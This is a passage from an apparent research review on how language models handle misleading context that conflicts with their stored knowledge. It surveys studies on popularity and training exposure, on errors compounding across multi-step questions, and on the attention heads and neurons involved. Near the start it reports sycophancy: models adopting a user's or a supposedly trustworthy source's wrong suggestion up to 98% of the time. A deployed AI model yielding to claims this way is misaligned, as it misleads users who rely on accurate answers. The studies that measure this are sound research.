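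*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related effect for moral judgments, which have no agreed true answer. GPT-4o adopted a position 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to the model's own past judgment, 44% when to the user, and 17% when to another AI. The effect was much smaller in newer models, which fits the weak effect of "You said ..." on Claude and GPT-5.5.

Models can still follow a misleading claim after they have given an answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They used only multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly, so missing knowledge would not explain the errors. They introduced a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, either in the first message or after the model had answered, and raised the source's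 stated past accuracy in steps. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, and the pattern was similar whether or not they had already answered. Only the stated accuracy changed, while the question and claim stayed fixed, but the published curves average over many questions, so they don't show whether the shift on a single question is abrupt or gradual.

In another comparison, half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues note that models may differ because some give their initial answers a higher probability, which would make them harder to sway, regardless of who makes the claim.

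### What the popularity coefficient means

To turn a coefficient into odds, we need to know the base of the logarithm, which Jeripity Venkata does not state. For the individual models, we can infer from the rates in the table that it is the natural logarithm. Claude's log-odds fall by about 2.1 between the least and most popular groups, which at −0.391 per unit requires a difference of about 5.3 units. With natural logarithms, that is a 200-fold difference in page views, which is plausible for these groups. With base 10, it would be 200,000-fold, but the most popular subject in the whole sample has only about 18,000 times as many views as the least popular.

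The preprint also gives a coefficient of −0.918 for all five models together, about 2.3 times the typical figure for a single model, although pooling the models should produce a value within their range. The pooled analysis probably used base-10 logarithms and the single-model analyses natural ones, since the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303. Dividing −0.918 by 2.303 gives −0.40, in line with the other coefficients. Without this conversion, popularity would wrongly appear to have more than twice the effect in the pooled data.

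For Claude, multiplying a subject's page views by 2.7 multiplies the odds of following the false sentence by e^−0.391, or 0.68. A tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds by 0.41. If Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time for subjects with 100 views a month, the formula gives 89% at 1,000 views, 76% at 10,000 and 56% at 100,000. Page views would have to increase about 75,000-fold for the rate to fall from 90% to 10%.

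This very gradual change appears across different facts. The misleading context was always one sentence, and each model answered each question once at a temperature of 0, so the result for any single fact is a yes or a no. Llama followed the sentence on 54% of the most popular subjects. On each of those questions, reading the sentence may have raised the probability of the false answer from 1% to 99%, or only from 45% to 51%. The rates for the three groups and the fitted curve would be the same in either case, so their slope reflects only how loosely popularity predicts which answers change.

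The instruction had a larger effect than popularity. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to rely on their own knowledge, they followed it between 6.1% (GPT-5.5) and 70.8% (DeepSeek) of the time. Popularity still mattered under the second instruction. Llama's rate, for example, fell from 55.9% for the least popular subjects to 27.3% for the most popular, although each group had only about 33 questions.

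### Counting exposure in the training text

Page views are only a guess at what a model read in training. For Pythia, researchers can search the training text itself. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* compares such counts with two measures of how much context changes a model's answers. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

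The sum runs over all possible answers a. The persuasion score is zero if the context leaves every probability unchanged. If a passage changes the probability of Paris from 99% to 50% and that of Néma from 1% to 50%, the score is 1.61. The susceptibility score of a question about a given person, place or thing is its average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by each context's probability.

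These scores measure movement in any direction. If a model starts undecided between the two cities and a passage raises the probability of Paris to 99%, the score is 0.64, even though the passage supports the truth. High susceptibility can therefore mean only that the model had no firm answer to begin with, not that it readily accepts falsehoods.

The researchers calculated the scores for 122 types of question, each with 50 real names and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types when the questions were open-ended, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. For real facts, susceptibility fell as the name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The main pattern was that rare facts ranged from very susceptible to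 hardly susceptible, while few frequent facts were very susceptible, so frequent exposure seems to protect a fact.

The effect of exposure does not appear in every model. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) found it using prompts that gave a country the wrong capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models, measuring exposure by how common a country's name is in ordinary text. Seventeen of the models gave the true capital clearly more often for countries with common names. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect.

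Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have learned even the rare capitals thoroughly, since Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, their word counts may not match Qwen3's training text. They also found that the wording of the question could matter far more than the country. When they replaced the plain question with a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of", the rate at which Qwen3-14B relied on stored knowledge changed by 95 percentage points.

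### Do well-known facts need more false sentences?

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring a delay, because they varied both the strength of the stored knowledge and the number of false sentences. The models chose between the stored answer, the false one and "Uncertain". All six models gave more consistent answers to Natural Questions than to PopQA. The table shows how often GPT-4 kept its stored answer.

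| False text | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| The same sentence twice | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| The same sentence three times | 2.6% | 17.3% |
| One sentence and two rewordings | 1.3% | 11.3% |

On PopQA, one misleading sentence overrode most of the stored answers. On Natural Questions, whose facts are better known, it overrode only half, and a second copy overrode another 30%. For those questions, the switching point lies between one sentence and two, as expected if stronger knowledge delays the shift. Adding a whole sentence at a time is too coarse to show whether the probability of the misleading answer rose gradually in between. Not every model showed the delay. Repetition made almost no difference to ChatGPT, which kept 19.5% of its answers on Natural Questions after one copy and 22.1% after three.

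The two collections differ in other ways besides how well models know them, but the pattern also holds within each one. In every model, the share of stored answers kept after one false sentence rose with the memory strength score. But other features of the test could outweigh memory strength. ChatGPT kept 24.5% of its answers when they were people and 9.2% when they were dates or years, although its answers about time were more consistent across rewordings. When Li and colleagues listed the false option before the stored one, the share of PopQA answers that Llama2-7B kept rose from 0.4% to 59.4%. Claude 3.5 often abstained instead of accepting the false answer. On Natural Questions, it kept 2.0% of its answers after one false sentence but chose "Uncertain" 41.6% of the time.

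### Facts that change over time

One study seems to contradict all this, because models abandoned the most stable facts most often. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared static facts, which had no edits on the public database Wikidata, with temporal facts, which had more than one edit, and disputed facts from controversial Wikipedia articles. They expected the training data to contain several competing answers to the temporal and disputed questions. Llama-2 switched to the answer in the context in 78.4% of static cases, 61.0% of temporal cases and 63.8% of disputed cases. Two other small models, Mistral and Qwen2, showed the same order. The number of edits correlated negatively with persuasion (−0.27), and this correlation was stronger than the one between popularity and persuasion (0.10 in absolute value). *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of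 Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a written keynote address, still describes a fact's tendency to change as the strongest and most consistent sign that context will fail to persuade a model.

But models don't necessarily know static facts well. Without context, the three models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. Each question also came with two contexts, one genuine and one altered, and Marjanović and colleagues counted a switch to either as persuasion. So in many of the static cases where a model was easily persuaded, it probably had no correct answer to begin with, or the context corrected it.

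Jeripity Venkata found no effect of edits in his own data once he took popularity into account. (He cites the earlier correlation with popularity as −0.10, but it was positive.) His questions were mostly about settled matters, such as who directed a film, and he counted all edits to a subject's entry, not just edits to the fact in question. For such facts, the edit count probably reflects how active the editors are more than whether the answer has changed. Neither study therefore rules out the other's result.

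### Where reliance on confidence comes from

A model does not necessarily rely more on its stored answers when it is more confident of them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, looked for the features of training text that make models do so. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, so they controlled every fact the models saw.

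When each document mentioned a fact only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use context. When documents repeated each fact in different words, it learned to do both. But when the context contradicted a stored fact, the model followed the context almost regardless of how confident it was in its stored answer. The researchers then introduced errors into the first mention of 1% of the facts, leaving the later mention correct. As training went on, the model shifted towards its stored answers. They argue that copying from earlier text was now right at most 99% of the time, so recall became the better way to predict the next words once it was more reliable than that.

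But this also made the model gradually lose the ability to use context. By the end of training, it could extract facts about unfamiliar people from a passage only 31.5% of the time. The figure was 84.0% when the researchers made a few people very common in the training text and most people rare, as in real text. The model then kept its stored answers for the most common 5% of people and followed the context for the rarest 5%. Its preference for stored answers rose with its confidence. Together, repetition, occasional errors and uneven exposure could explain why popularity and confidence predict resistance to misleading context in models trained on the web.

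Later training can undo a model's preference for its stored knowledge. Before instruction training, Pythia-6.9B kept its stored answer in 86.8% of conflicts and followed the context in 5.3%. Afterwards it kept its stored answer in 18.3% and followed the context in 77.7%. Olmo-7B, another open research model, showed the same reversal. This helps explain why a single sentence can override almost everything a commercial assistant knows. But later training can also have the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on stored knowledge by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Mistral's Ministral-3 models. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the training text may be one reason for such differences. Further training on text without errors made a model rely less on its stored answers.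 A model that had hardly ever resisted the context began to keep the stored answers it was most confident of after further training on text with errors.

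## Do more complex questions shift sooner?

Nearly all the questions discussed so far ask for a single fact. A more complex question gives misleading context more opportunities to cause an error, so a model might abandon the right answer at a lower dose. A question can be complex in at least three ways. It may ask for several separate facts, such as the founding dates of two cities. It may need several reasoning steps, each using the previous result, as in "Which river flows through the capital of France?" Or it may depend heavily on stored knowledge, even if it involves only one fact. For example, a model needs stored knowledge to name the real capital of France despite a misleading passage about Néma, but not to copy a sentence from that passage.

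### The same fact in different tasks

*Task Matters* tests how much stored knowledge a task demands. Sun and colleagues kept the fact the same and changed what they asked the model to do with it. For example, a model might believe that ejected boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. It is then given a passage that supports this belief, a plausible one that attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, or an implausible one about an alien dance party.

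In the copying task, the model extracts the sentence that answers the question. In the passage task, it answers from the passage alone, and in the memory task, it ignores the passage and uses only what it knows. In the other two tasks, the model must give both conflicting answers. In one, it receives a passage that contradicts what it knows and must add its own view, and in the other, it receives two opposing passages and must report the disagreement.

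The table shows how many points five open models gained or lost when a plausible passage that contradicted them replaced the one that agreed with them. The copying scores measure overlap with the acceptable sentences, and the other scores measure accuracy.

| Model | Copying task | Passage task | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +11.8 | −7.9 | −43.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | −0.1 | −9.9 | −25.9 |
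| Mistral-7B | +0.6 | −36.8 | −44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.7 | −31.6 | −34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1 | −17.2 | −51.0 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy on the memory task fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a conflict does more harm when a task requires more knowledge, and the table supports this. With implausible passages, however, GPT-5.2 lost only 17 points on the memory task, compared with the 31 mentioned earlier for the passage task, and four of the five open models also lost more on the passage task. This is probably because models tend to follow plausible passages and fall back on stored knowledge when a passage is absurd. Accuracy would then fall more on the task that requires the source the model isn't using.

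The tasks that require two answers are harder to compare with the rest. They are scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's chosen answers that are right with the share of the right answers it chose. A model that chooses only one of the two right answers scores 67. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 89.9 to 62.7 when it had to combine a plausible contradicting passage with its own knowledge, but it could have lost most of those points just by continuing to give a single answer. Some of the lost points also may not reflect errors, because Sun and colleagues chose questions with more than one acceptable answer.

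Sun and colleagues also tested rationales, which are explanations added to the passage, not reasoning written by the model. Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the passage task from 70.2% to 85.5%, but lowered it on the memory task from 25.7% to 4.1%. All five open models did worse on the memory task with the explanation, and four did better on the passage task. Repeating the original passage to roughly match the length of the version with the explanation also helped on the passage task, but drew models away from their stored knowledge less than the explanation did.

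A passage can also affect two tasks differently when both depend on it. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) placed a scene, such as a warehouse full of dried beans, up to about 128,000 tokens before the sentence "Riley spilled the beans". When asked about the scene, eight models identified it correctly at least 98.9% of the time. But in cases where they would have misread the phrase without the scene, it corrected their reading 80.6% to 100% of the time. Because the scene was true, failing to use it was an error, though ignoring a false passage in the same way would have protected the models from being misled.

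### How errors add up over several facts

Suppose a question needs k facts, and misleading text overrides each one independently with probability q. The probability that it overrides at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 20% and a question needs four facts, the chance of getting at least one fact wrong is 59%. If one wrong fact is enough to make the answer wrong, a model that is fairly robust on single facts would fail most such questions.

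The probability q depends on the dose. In the earlier worked example, it follows a logistic curve with a = −4 and b = 1. The next table applies the same curve to each of the k facts.

| Facts needed | Dose at which failure reaches 50% | Range from 10% to 90% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Questions that need more facts fail at considerably lower doses, but the failure is only slightly more abrupt. The range never falls below about 3.1 units of dose, however many facts a question needs. Final accuracy can still appear to collapse. Between doses of 1 and 3, the risk for each fact rises from 5% to 27%, while the failure rate for a four-fact question rises from 18% to 71%. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain apparent jumps in the abilities of larger models.

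If each fact instead flips abruptly at its own dose, the question fails at the lowest of those doses. If the doses are spread evenly between 0 and 8, the average dose at failure is 4 for a question that relies on one fact and 1.6 for one that relies on four.

All of this assumes that the misleading text targets every fact. If it targets only one, the failure rate is q, whether the question needs one fact or ten. A single false passage should therefore make a model fail sooner on longer questions only if it also disrupts the other steps.

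*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values of q. It tested six open models on multiple-choice questions that needed one fact, using only questions that each model answered correctly without context. A single false statement led the models to the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. Some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses. On a smaller set, the rate fell from 71.1% to 57.9% when the researchers required a correct answer under three orderings of the options and averaged the results over those orderings. Even so, models fail on one fact so often after a single false statement that requiring more facts leaves little room for a further effect.

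When a correct statement accompanied the false one, the rate in the main test fell to 21.0%. It was 3.9% when the correct statement came first and 38.1% when the false one came first. If the facts were independent, a question that needed four of them would fail about 15% of the time with the correct statements first and about 85% of the time with the false ones first.

But a model's errors on different facts are unlikely to be independent. If each of four facts carries a 20% risk, the risk for the whole question could be anywhere from about 20%, if the model tends to accept either all the false statements or none, to 80%, if the failures never coincide. The 59% estimate is one value in this range, and it does not account for the fact that a mistake at one step can cause another.

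### What multi-step questions show

*HyperProve* (2026), a study of a system that searches for evidence one step at a time, describes a mistake of this kind. The correct chain for one question ran from California to Samuel Brannan to Sacramento to Rio Linda. At the second step, the system chose Francis J. Banfield instead of Brannan. It then found coherent evidence about New York City, which concerned the wrong person, and answered New Jersey.

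Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, counted such failures. (They are a different team from Feng, Lu and colleagues, who studied medical diagnosis.) They tested the number of facts and the number of steps, using 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics that each needed about four or five facts. One question asked for the birthplace of the UK prime minister's spouse. They identified the facts each model had wrong, supplied the correct ones in the prompt, and checked whether the model's reasoning used them. This is the reverse of misleading context, because the prompt corrected false knowledge stored in the model.

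Across the three subjects, 7.9% to 14.6% of the facts were the first in their question that a model failed to use correctly. Another 7.6% to 32.2% were later failures in the same question, which the researchers attribute to the first mistake. In at least one subject, these later failures made up more than two-thirds of all failures, compared with the roughly half expected if failures were independent. This suggests that one error leads to others, but the figures average over strong and weak models, and a weak model that fails on most facts would produce the same clustering even if its errors were independent.

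A model can also reach the right answer from a wrong fact. Feng, Chen and colleagues note that a model asked where a head of state's spouse was born may use the wrong head of state and still name the right birthplace, because both leaders' spouses were born in the same place. The formula would count that question as a failure.

Extra text doesn't consistently do more harm as questions require more steps. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) compared questions with two, three and four steps. Fetching new passages at every step reduced accuracy by 2.1% on three-step questions, which the researchers attribute to unnecessary passages that misled later steps. But the same method produced large gains on four-step questions. The passages were retrieved automatically and not written to mislead, so the result doesn't show whether deliberately misleading text does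 more harm on questions with more steps.

### Harder medical and mathematical questions

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that misleading context reduced models' average accuracy on medical questions from 71.1% to 38.0%. The study covers five sets of questions that differ in difficulty, but a question may be hard because it needs one obscure fact rather than many facts or steps.

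Whether harder questions suffer more depends on how the loss is measured. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.2% on one of the easier sets and from 56.5% to 34.1% on a harder one. The losses are almost equal in percentage points (23 and 22), but the harder set lost a larger share of its original accuracy (40%, compared with 25%). The largest loss in percentage points, 36, came on a set of intermediate difficulty.

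In mathematics, irrelevant context lowered scores most on the easiest problems. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, had a language model add irrelevant conditions to problems from three collections. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell by 14.6 points on GSM8K, the easiest collection, and by 6.8 and 8.4 points on the two harder ones. The added conditions were supposed to leave the answers unchanged, but if some did change an answer, part of the drop comes from faulty questions.

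### Does longer reasoning protect a model?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may detect a false claim, but the reasoning may itself be wrong, and every later step depends on it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in two small models with 4 billion weights. They collected answers to 2,500 problems and had a larger model find the faulty step behind each wrong answer. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model turned it into a separate question and asked the small model that question without the preceding reasoning. For nearly 70% of wrong answers, the small model had made a factual error in its reasoning but answered the separate question correctly. The share for Qwen3-4B-Instruct was 68%, or 59% when a different large model did the judging.

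The misleading context here was the model's own earlier reasoning, not a false passage from outside, and the comparison may exaggerate its effect. A model that recalls a fact correctly 60% of the time, with or without context, will sometimes get it wrong in its reasoning and right when asked separately. To rule this out, the researchers would need to sample the faulty step several times and compare the error rate with the one on the separate question.

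A coherent chain of reasoning can also mislead another model that reads it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak models accepted more answers as correct when they could see the reasoning behind them. One chain began by linking a Green Day song to the wrong album, then built a consistent account on that mistake.

Reasoning seems to raise accuracy without reducing the loss caused by misleading external text. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the medical questions fell 27 points with reasoning switched off (from 74.9% to 47.8%) and 28 points with a medium amount of reasoning (from 81.3% to 53.0%).

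Longer thinking had mixed effects in the study by Feng, Chen and colleagues, which gave models true facts. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers before and after the change to longer thinking. The last row compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, which the researchers assume have the same stored knowledge.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 90.9 → 51.2 | 57.6 → 75.6 |
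| Qwen-3 4B | 94.1 → 63.4 | 74.2 → 87.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 91.6 → 93.7 | 87.0 → 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini → o4-mini | 93.7 → 93.8 | 98.7 → 98.7 |

The paper's claim that longer thinking made the Qwen-3 models worse is based on a stricter score that also requires the reasoning to include every necessary fact. On mathematics, the smallest model's strict score fell from 49.2% to 7.1% while its answers improved. On general knowledge, however, the two smaller models gave far fewer correct answers, so longer thinking can make a weak model less able to use information in the prompt.

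Context may also make models check their work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that when the prompt contained extra text, models reasoned more briefly on mathematical problems and were less likely to start checking their work. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of the reasoning recovered part of the lost accuracy, but it helped more when the prompt had no extra text.

### An experiment that would answer the question

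No published study appears to vary both the complexity of a question and the amount of misleading text in small steps. *Task Matters* comes close by combining tasks that demand different amounts of stored knowledge with plain, repeated and explained versions of a passage, but it has too few conditions, and they differ too much, to trace a curve. *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025) varied the number of retrieved statements for questions of different lengths, but the added statements were noise rather than falsehoods. Accuracy generally rose with more statements on short questions and peaked at an intermediate number on long ones. *GRADE* (2025) arranged questions in a grid by number of steps (two to five) and retrieval difficulty (four levels). The missing experiment could use a similar grid, with the amount of false text in place of retrieval difficulty.

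The experimenter could build questions of different lengths around the same fact:

| Steps | Question | Answer if the capital is Paris | Answer if the capital is Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of France? | Paris | Lyon |
| 2 | Which main river flows through it? | Seine | Rhône |
| 3 | Into which sea does that river flow? | English Channel | Mediterranean |

Each question would have to be self-contained. The experimenter would keep only chains that the model answers correctly without context, and check that it also knows Lyon's river and where that river ends. The prompt would then contain from zero to, say, ten statements that Lyon is the capital. For each number of statements, the experimenter would measure the log-odds of the answer that follows from Lyon against the one that follows from Paris. If the three log-odds curves coincide, the extra steps don't affect how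 easily the model switches from Paris to Lyon. If the curves for longer questions reach zero with fewer statements, complexity makes the model shift sooner, and the slopes would show whether it also makes the shift more abrupt.

A further set of prompts would contain false statements about one, two or all three of the facts, with the same number of statements about each. This would test the formula for combined errors, including its assumption of independence. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar design, in which each fact in a three-step chain comes from an assigned source, such as the model's original weights or the prompt. Its scoring separates answers that stop at an earlier step from answers that match nothing in the chain. Some unmatched answers, such as "Skaern Vault", combined the names of two entries in the evidence.

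Experimenters should also check that the edited passages support the false answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced every occurrence of the original answer with a false one in the evidence for two-step questions. It kept a pair of passages only if another model drew the original answer from the unedited version and the false answer from the edited one.

When a model reasons before answering, its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, so measuring them once is not enough. The model may be almost certain of the Seine after one chain of reasoning and almost certain of the Rhône after another. The experimenter would need to generate many chains at every dose and count how often each answer appears. The resulting curve could rise gradually even if the model is nearly certain of its answer after every chain.

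## What changes inside the model as it shifts?

The measurements so far come from models' outputs. In open models, researchers can also examine the internal calculations and switch off parts of them to see which ones matter. If some component flipped from one state to another at a certain dose of misleading context, the shift would be abrupt in the model's internal calculations, not just in its greedy answer.

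### How recall and copying compete

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of the prompt as a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

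Recall of stored facts seems to depend heavily on the feed-forward layers. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which these layers act as a kind of lookup table that attention heads then read from. Copying from the prompt relies on attention heads called induction heads. If a prompt reads "The capital of France is Néma. The capital of France is", an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the same words and raises the score of the token that followed them.

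Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, write the score (logit) of a possible next token y as:

L(y) = ⟨x / ‖x‖, w_y⟩

Here x is the final vector, ‖x‖ is its length, and w_y is a fixed vector for the token y. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Because x is the sum of the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward layers, each contributes part of every token's score. Components that retrieve the stored fact raise the score of Paris, and those that copy from the prompt raise the score of Néma.

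Suppose Paris starts with a score of 10 and Néma with 4, and each misleading sentence lowers Paris by 0.5 and raises Néma by 1.5. Paris leads by 9 to 7 after two sentences, the two tie at 8.5 after three, and Néma leads by 10 to 8 after four. Both scores change gradually, but the greedy answer switches abruptly from Paris to Néma when Néma takes the lead, as in the earlier worked example.

The scores themselves could also change abruptly. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, and a small change in how well each token matches the head's query can move most of that attention from one token to another. Later layers also use the output of earlier ones, so a small early change can grow. Experiments would have to show whether either happens as misleading text accumulates.

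### Words in the prompt gain probability

Misleading text affects a model partly through the words it contains, regardless of what it claims. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions, such as which continent Greece is in, after showing them a statement about something else or a single random word. Tokens that had appeared in the prompt became more probable as answers, even when they were random, an effect the researchers call contextual entrainment. The tokens' probabilities usually started between 0.001% and 0.1% and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

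False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". Entrainment is therefore not purely mechanical copying, although the experiment doesn't explain why false statements strengthen it.

The effect is large as a ratio but usually too small to change the answer. On questions about capital cities, a statement about another country raised the distracting token's average score in Llama-3.1-8B from 8.75 to 12.99. The correct token's score also rose, from 19.51 to 20.68, perhaps because the statement made the expected kind of answer clearer. The correct token's lead shrank from 10.76 to 7.69, which still corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 in its favor.

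Niu and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible and, for capital cities, found 36 out of the model's 1,024. With these heads switched off, the statement raised the distracting token's score by only 0.14. In one example, they told the model that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked it for Nigeria's capital. Berlin and Moscow were the second and fourth most probable answers, although Berlin was not in the prompt. Switching off the heads moved them down to 53rd and 68th.

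In these prompts, the false statement and the question are about different subjects, so there is no knowledge conflict. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, included direct conflicts, such as placing "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. The table shows the models' accuracy on 297 factual questions.

| Text before the question | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | Average of six models |
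|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| True statement about another subject | 44.7% | 73.0% | 55.9% |
| False statement about the same subject | 22.4% | 55.3% | 46.5% |

False context cut the base model's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%, but a true and unrelated statement caused more than half as large a fall. In the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was lower with the true statement (7.6%) than with the false one (29.3%). Base models tend to continue a text rather than answer a question, so many of these errors may not involve accepting the false claim. The instruction-trained Llama's results are more informative. Its accuracy fell 6 percentage points with the true statement and 24 with the false one, so about 18 points come from the false claim itself or from its being about the subject of the question.

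Liu and Chu also measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes once it has appeared in the prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the average gain in log-probability per token for opinion statements fell from 3.91 (about 50 times more probable) at 0.6 billion weights to 3.35 (about 29 times) at 32 billion. For false factual statements, however, the gain rose slightly with size.

Entrainment fell partway or almost to zero, depending on which heads Liu and Chu switched off. The average gain across six models was 2.02 with all heads on. It fell to 1.11 when they switched off the 2% to 4% of heads that mattered for at least half of the 16 types of fact, and to 0.05 when they switched off a separate set for each type. This suggests that many heads each contribute part of the effect. But the figures are averages, and each head was either fully on or fully off. Liu and Chu tested accuracy with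 heads off only after true statements, where it rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, so they didn't show that switching heads off protects a model from false ones.

### Are there separate heads for memory and context?

In 2024, Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed dividing attention heads into "memory heads", which draw on stored knowledge, and "context heads", which draw on the context. They found that switching off one kind moved answers towards the other source. If each head served only one source, a shift could simply depend on which group had more influence on the answer.

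Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division does not hold when the form of the false text changes. They asked a small Gemma model for capital cities with no false text, with a single false sentence, or with a longer passage arguing for the false answer. Removing almost any component made the stored answer less probable when there was no false text, but more probable when the model was given the longer passage.

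Individual heads also changed roles. Li, Chen and Tong picked out the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single false sentence. When the model read the longer passage instead, removing two of them still raised that probability, by 4 and 8 percentage points, but removing the other two lowered it by 13 and 17. (The paper labels all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the false answer would seem to be a memory head. The reversal is the same under either label.)

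The set of heads Niu and colleagues found also varied with the type of fact, from 30 heads for national languages to 110 for companies' products. Liu and Chu found some heads in common across types, so the heads' roles are not arbitrary, but they seem to depend on what the model is reading.

The effects of removing individual heads don't add up when several are removed together. With the longer passage, the stored answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it only to 14%, even though removing any one of them alone had increased it. Li, Chen and Tong attribute the reversal to later heads, whose behaviour depends on what earlier ones have added to the residual stream.

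This complicates the earlier example, in which each sentence changed the scores by a fixed amount. The contributions add up at the final step, but the size of each depends on the others. Another false sentence could therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than the one before it.

Li, Chen and Tong's own control method avoids some of this interference by running the model twice. It records the outputs of a few selected heads in the first run, then adds scaled copies of them in the second. They report that this almost completely reverses the model's preference for the false answer, even after the longer passage. Varying the scale continuously could produce a smooth change in the scores. But their main measure is whether the final answer is correct, which would hide a gradual change on any one question.

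### Entropy neurons

A component could also affect the shift without favouring either answer. Entropy neurons are single units in a feed-forward layer that change how spread out the model's probabilities are while barely affecting the order of the tokens. Under the score formula, this could happen if a neuron adds to x in a direction almost perpendicular to every w_y, because ‖x‖ then grows and all the scores shrink in proportion. This is like raising the temperature, so a neuron that did nothing else could never change a greedy answer.

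Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons influence whether a model answers from its context or from memory. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded the greedy answer. They then fixed a few entropy neurons in the last layer at their average activation. This changed the source of the answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. In every model, though, it did so more often than fixing at least 91% of the random sets of neurons tested for comparison.

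Researchers have concluded that entropy neurons hold back copying from the context, but the evidence is weaker for answers that came from stored knowledge. In Llama-3-8B, intervening on entropy neurons changed 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither stored knowledge nor the prompt to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Only 0.5% of the stored answers changed this way, compared with 0.9% for random neurons. The effect on stored answers was clearest in Mistral-7B, where 2.2% changed, compared with 0.6% for random neurons.

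When Tighidet and colleagues fixed the same neurons near the top of their usual range, the source changed in 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's cases, up from 0.5% at the average setting. In the other four models, it changed in at most 7.8% of cases. They did not raise the activations in small steps, so the jump in Llama may not be an abrupt switch. The score also counts changes to answers that match neither source, and fixing the neurons this high may simply have stopped the model from answering sensibly.

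### A single direction for relying on context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a more direct way to control how much a model relies on context. They trained models from three families to obey an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. If the prompt said that the capital of France is London, the right answer was Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. The trained models were 85% to 95% accurate on this task.

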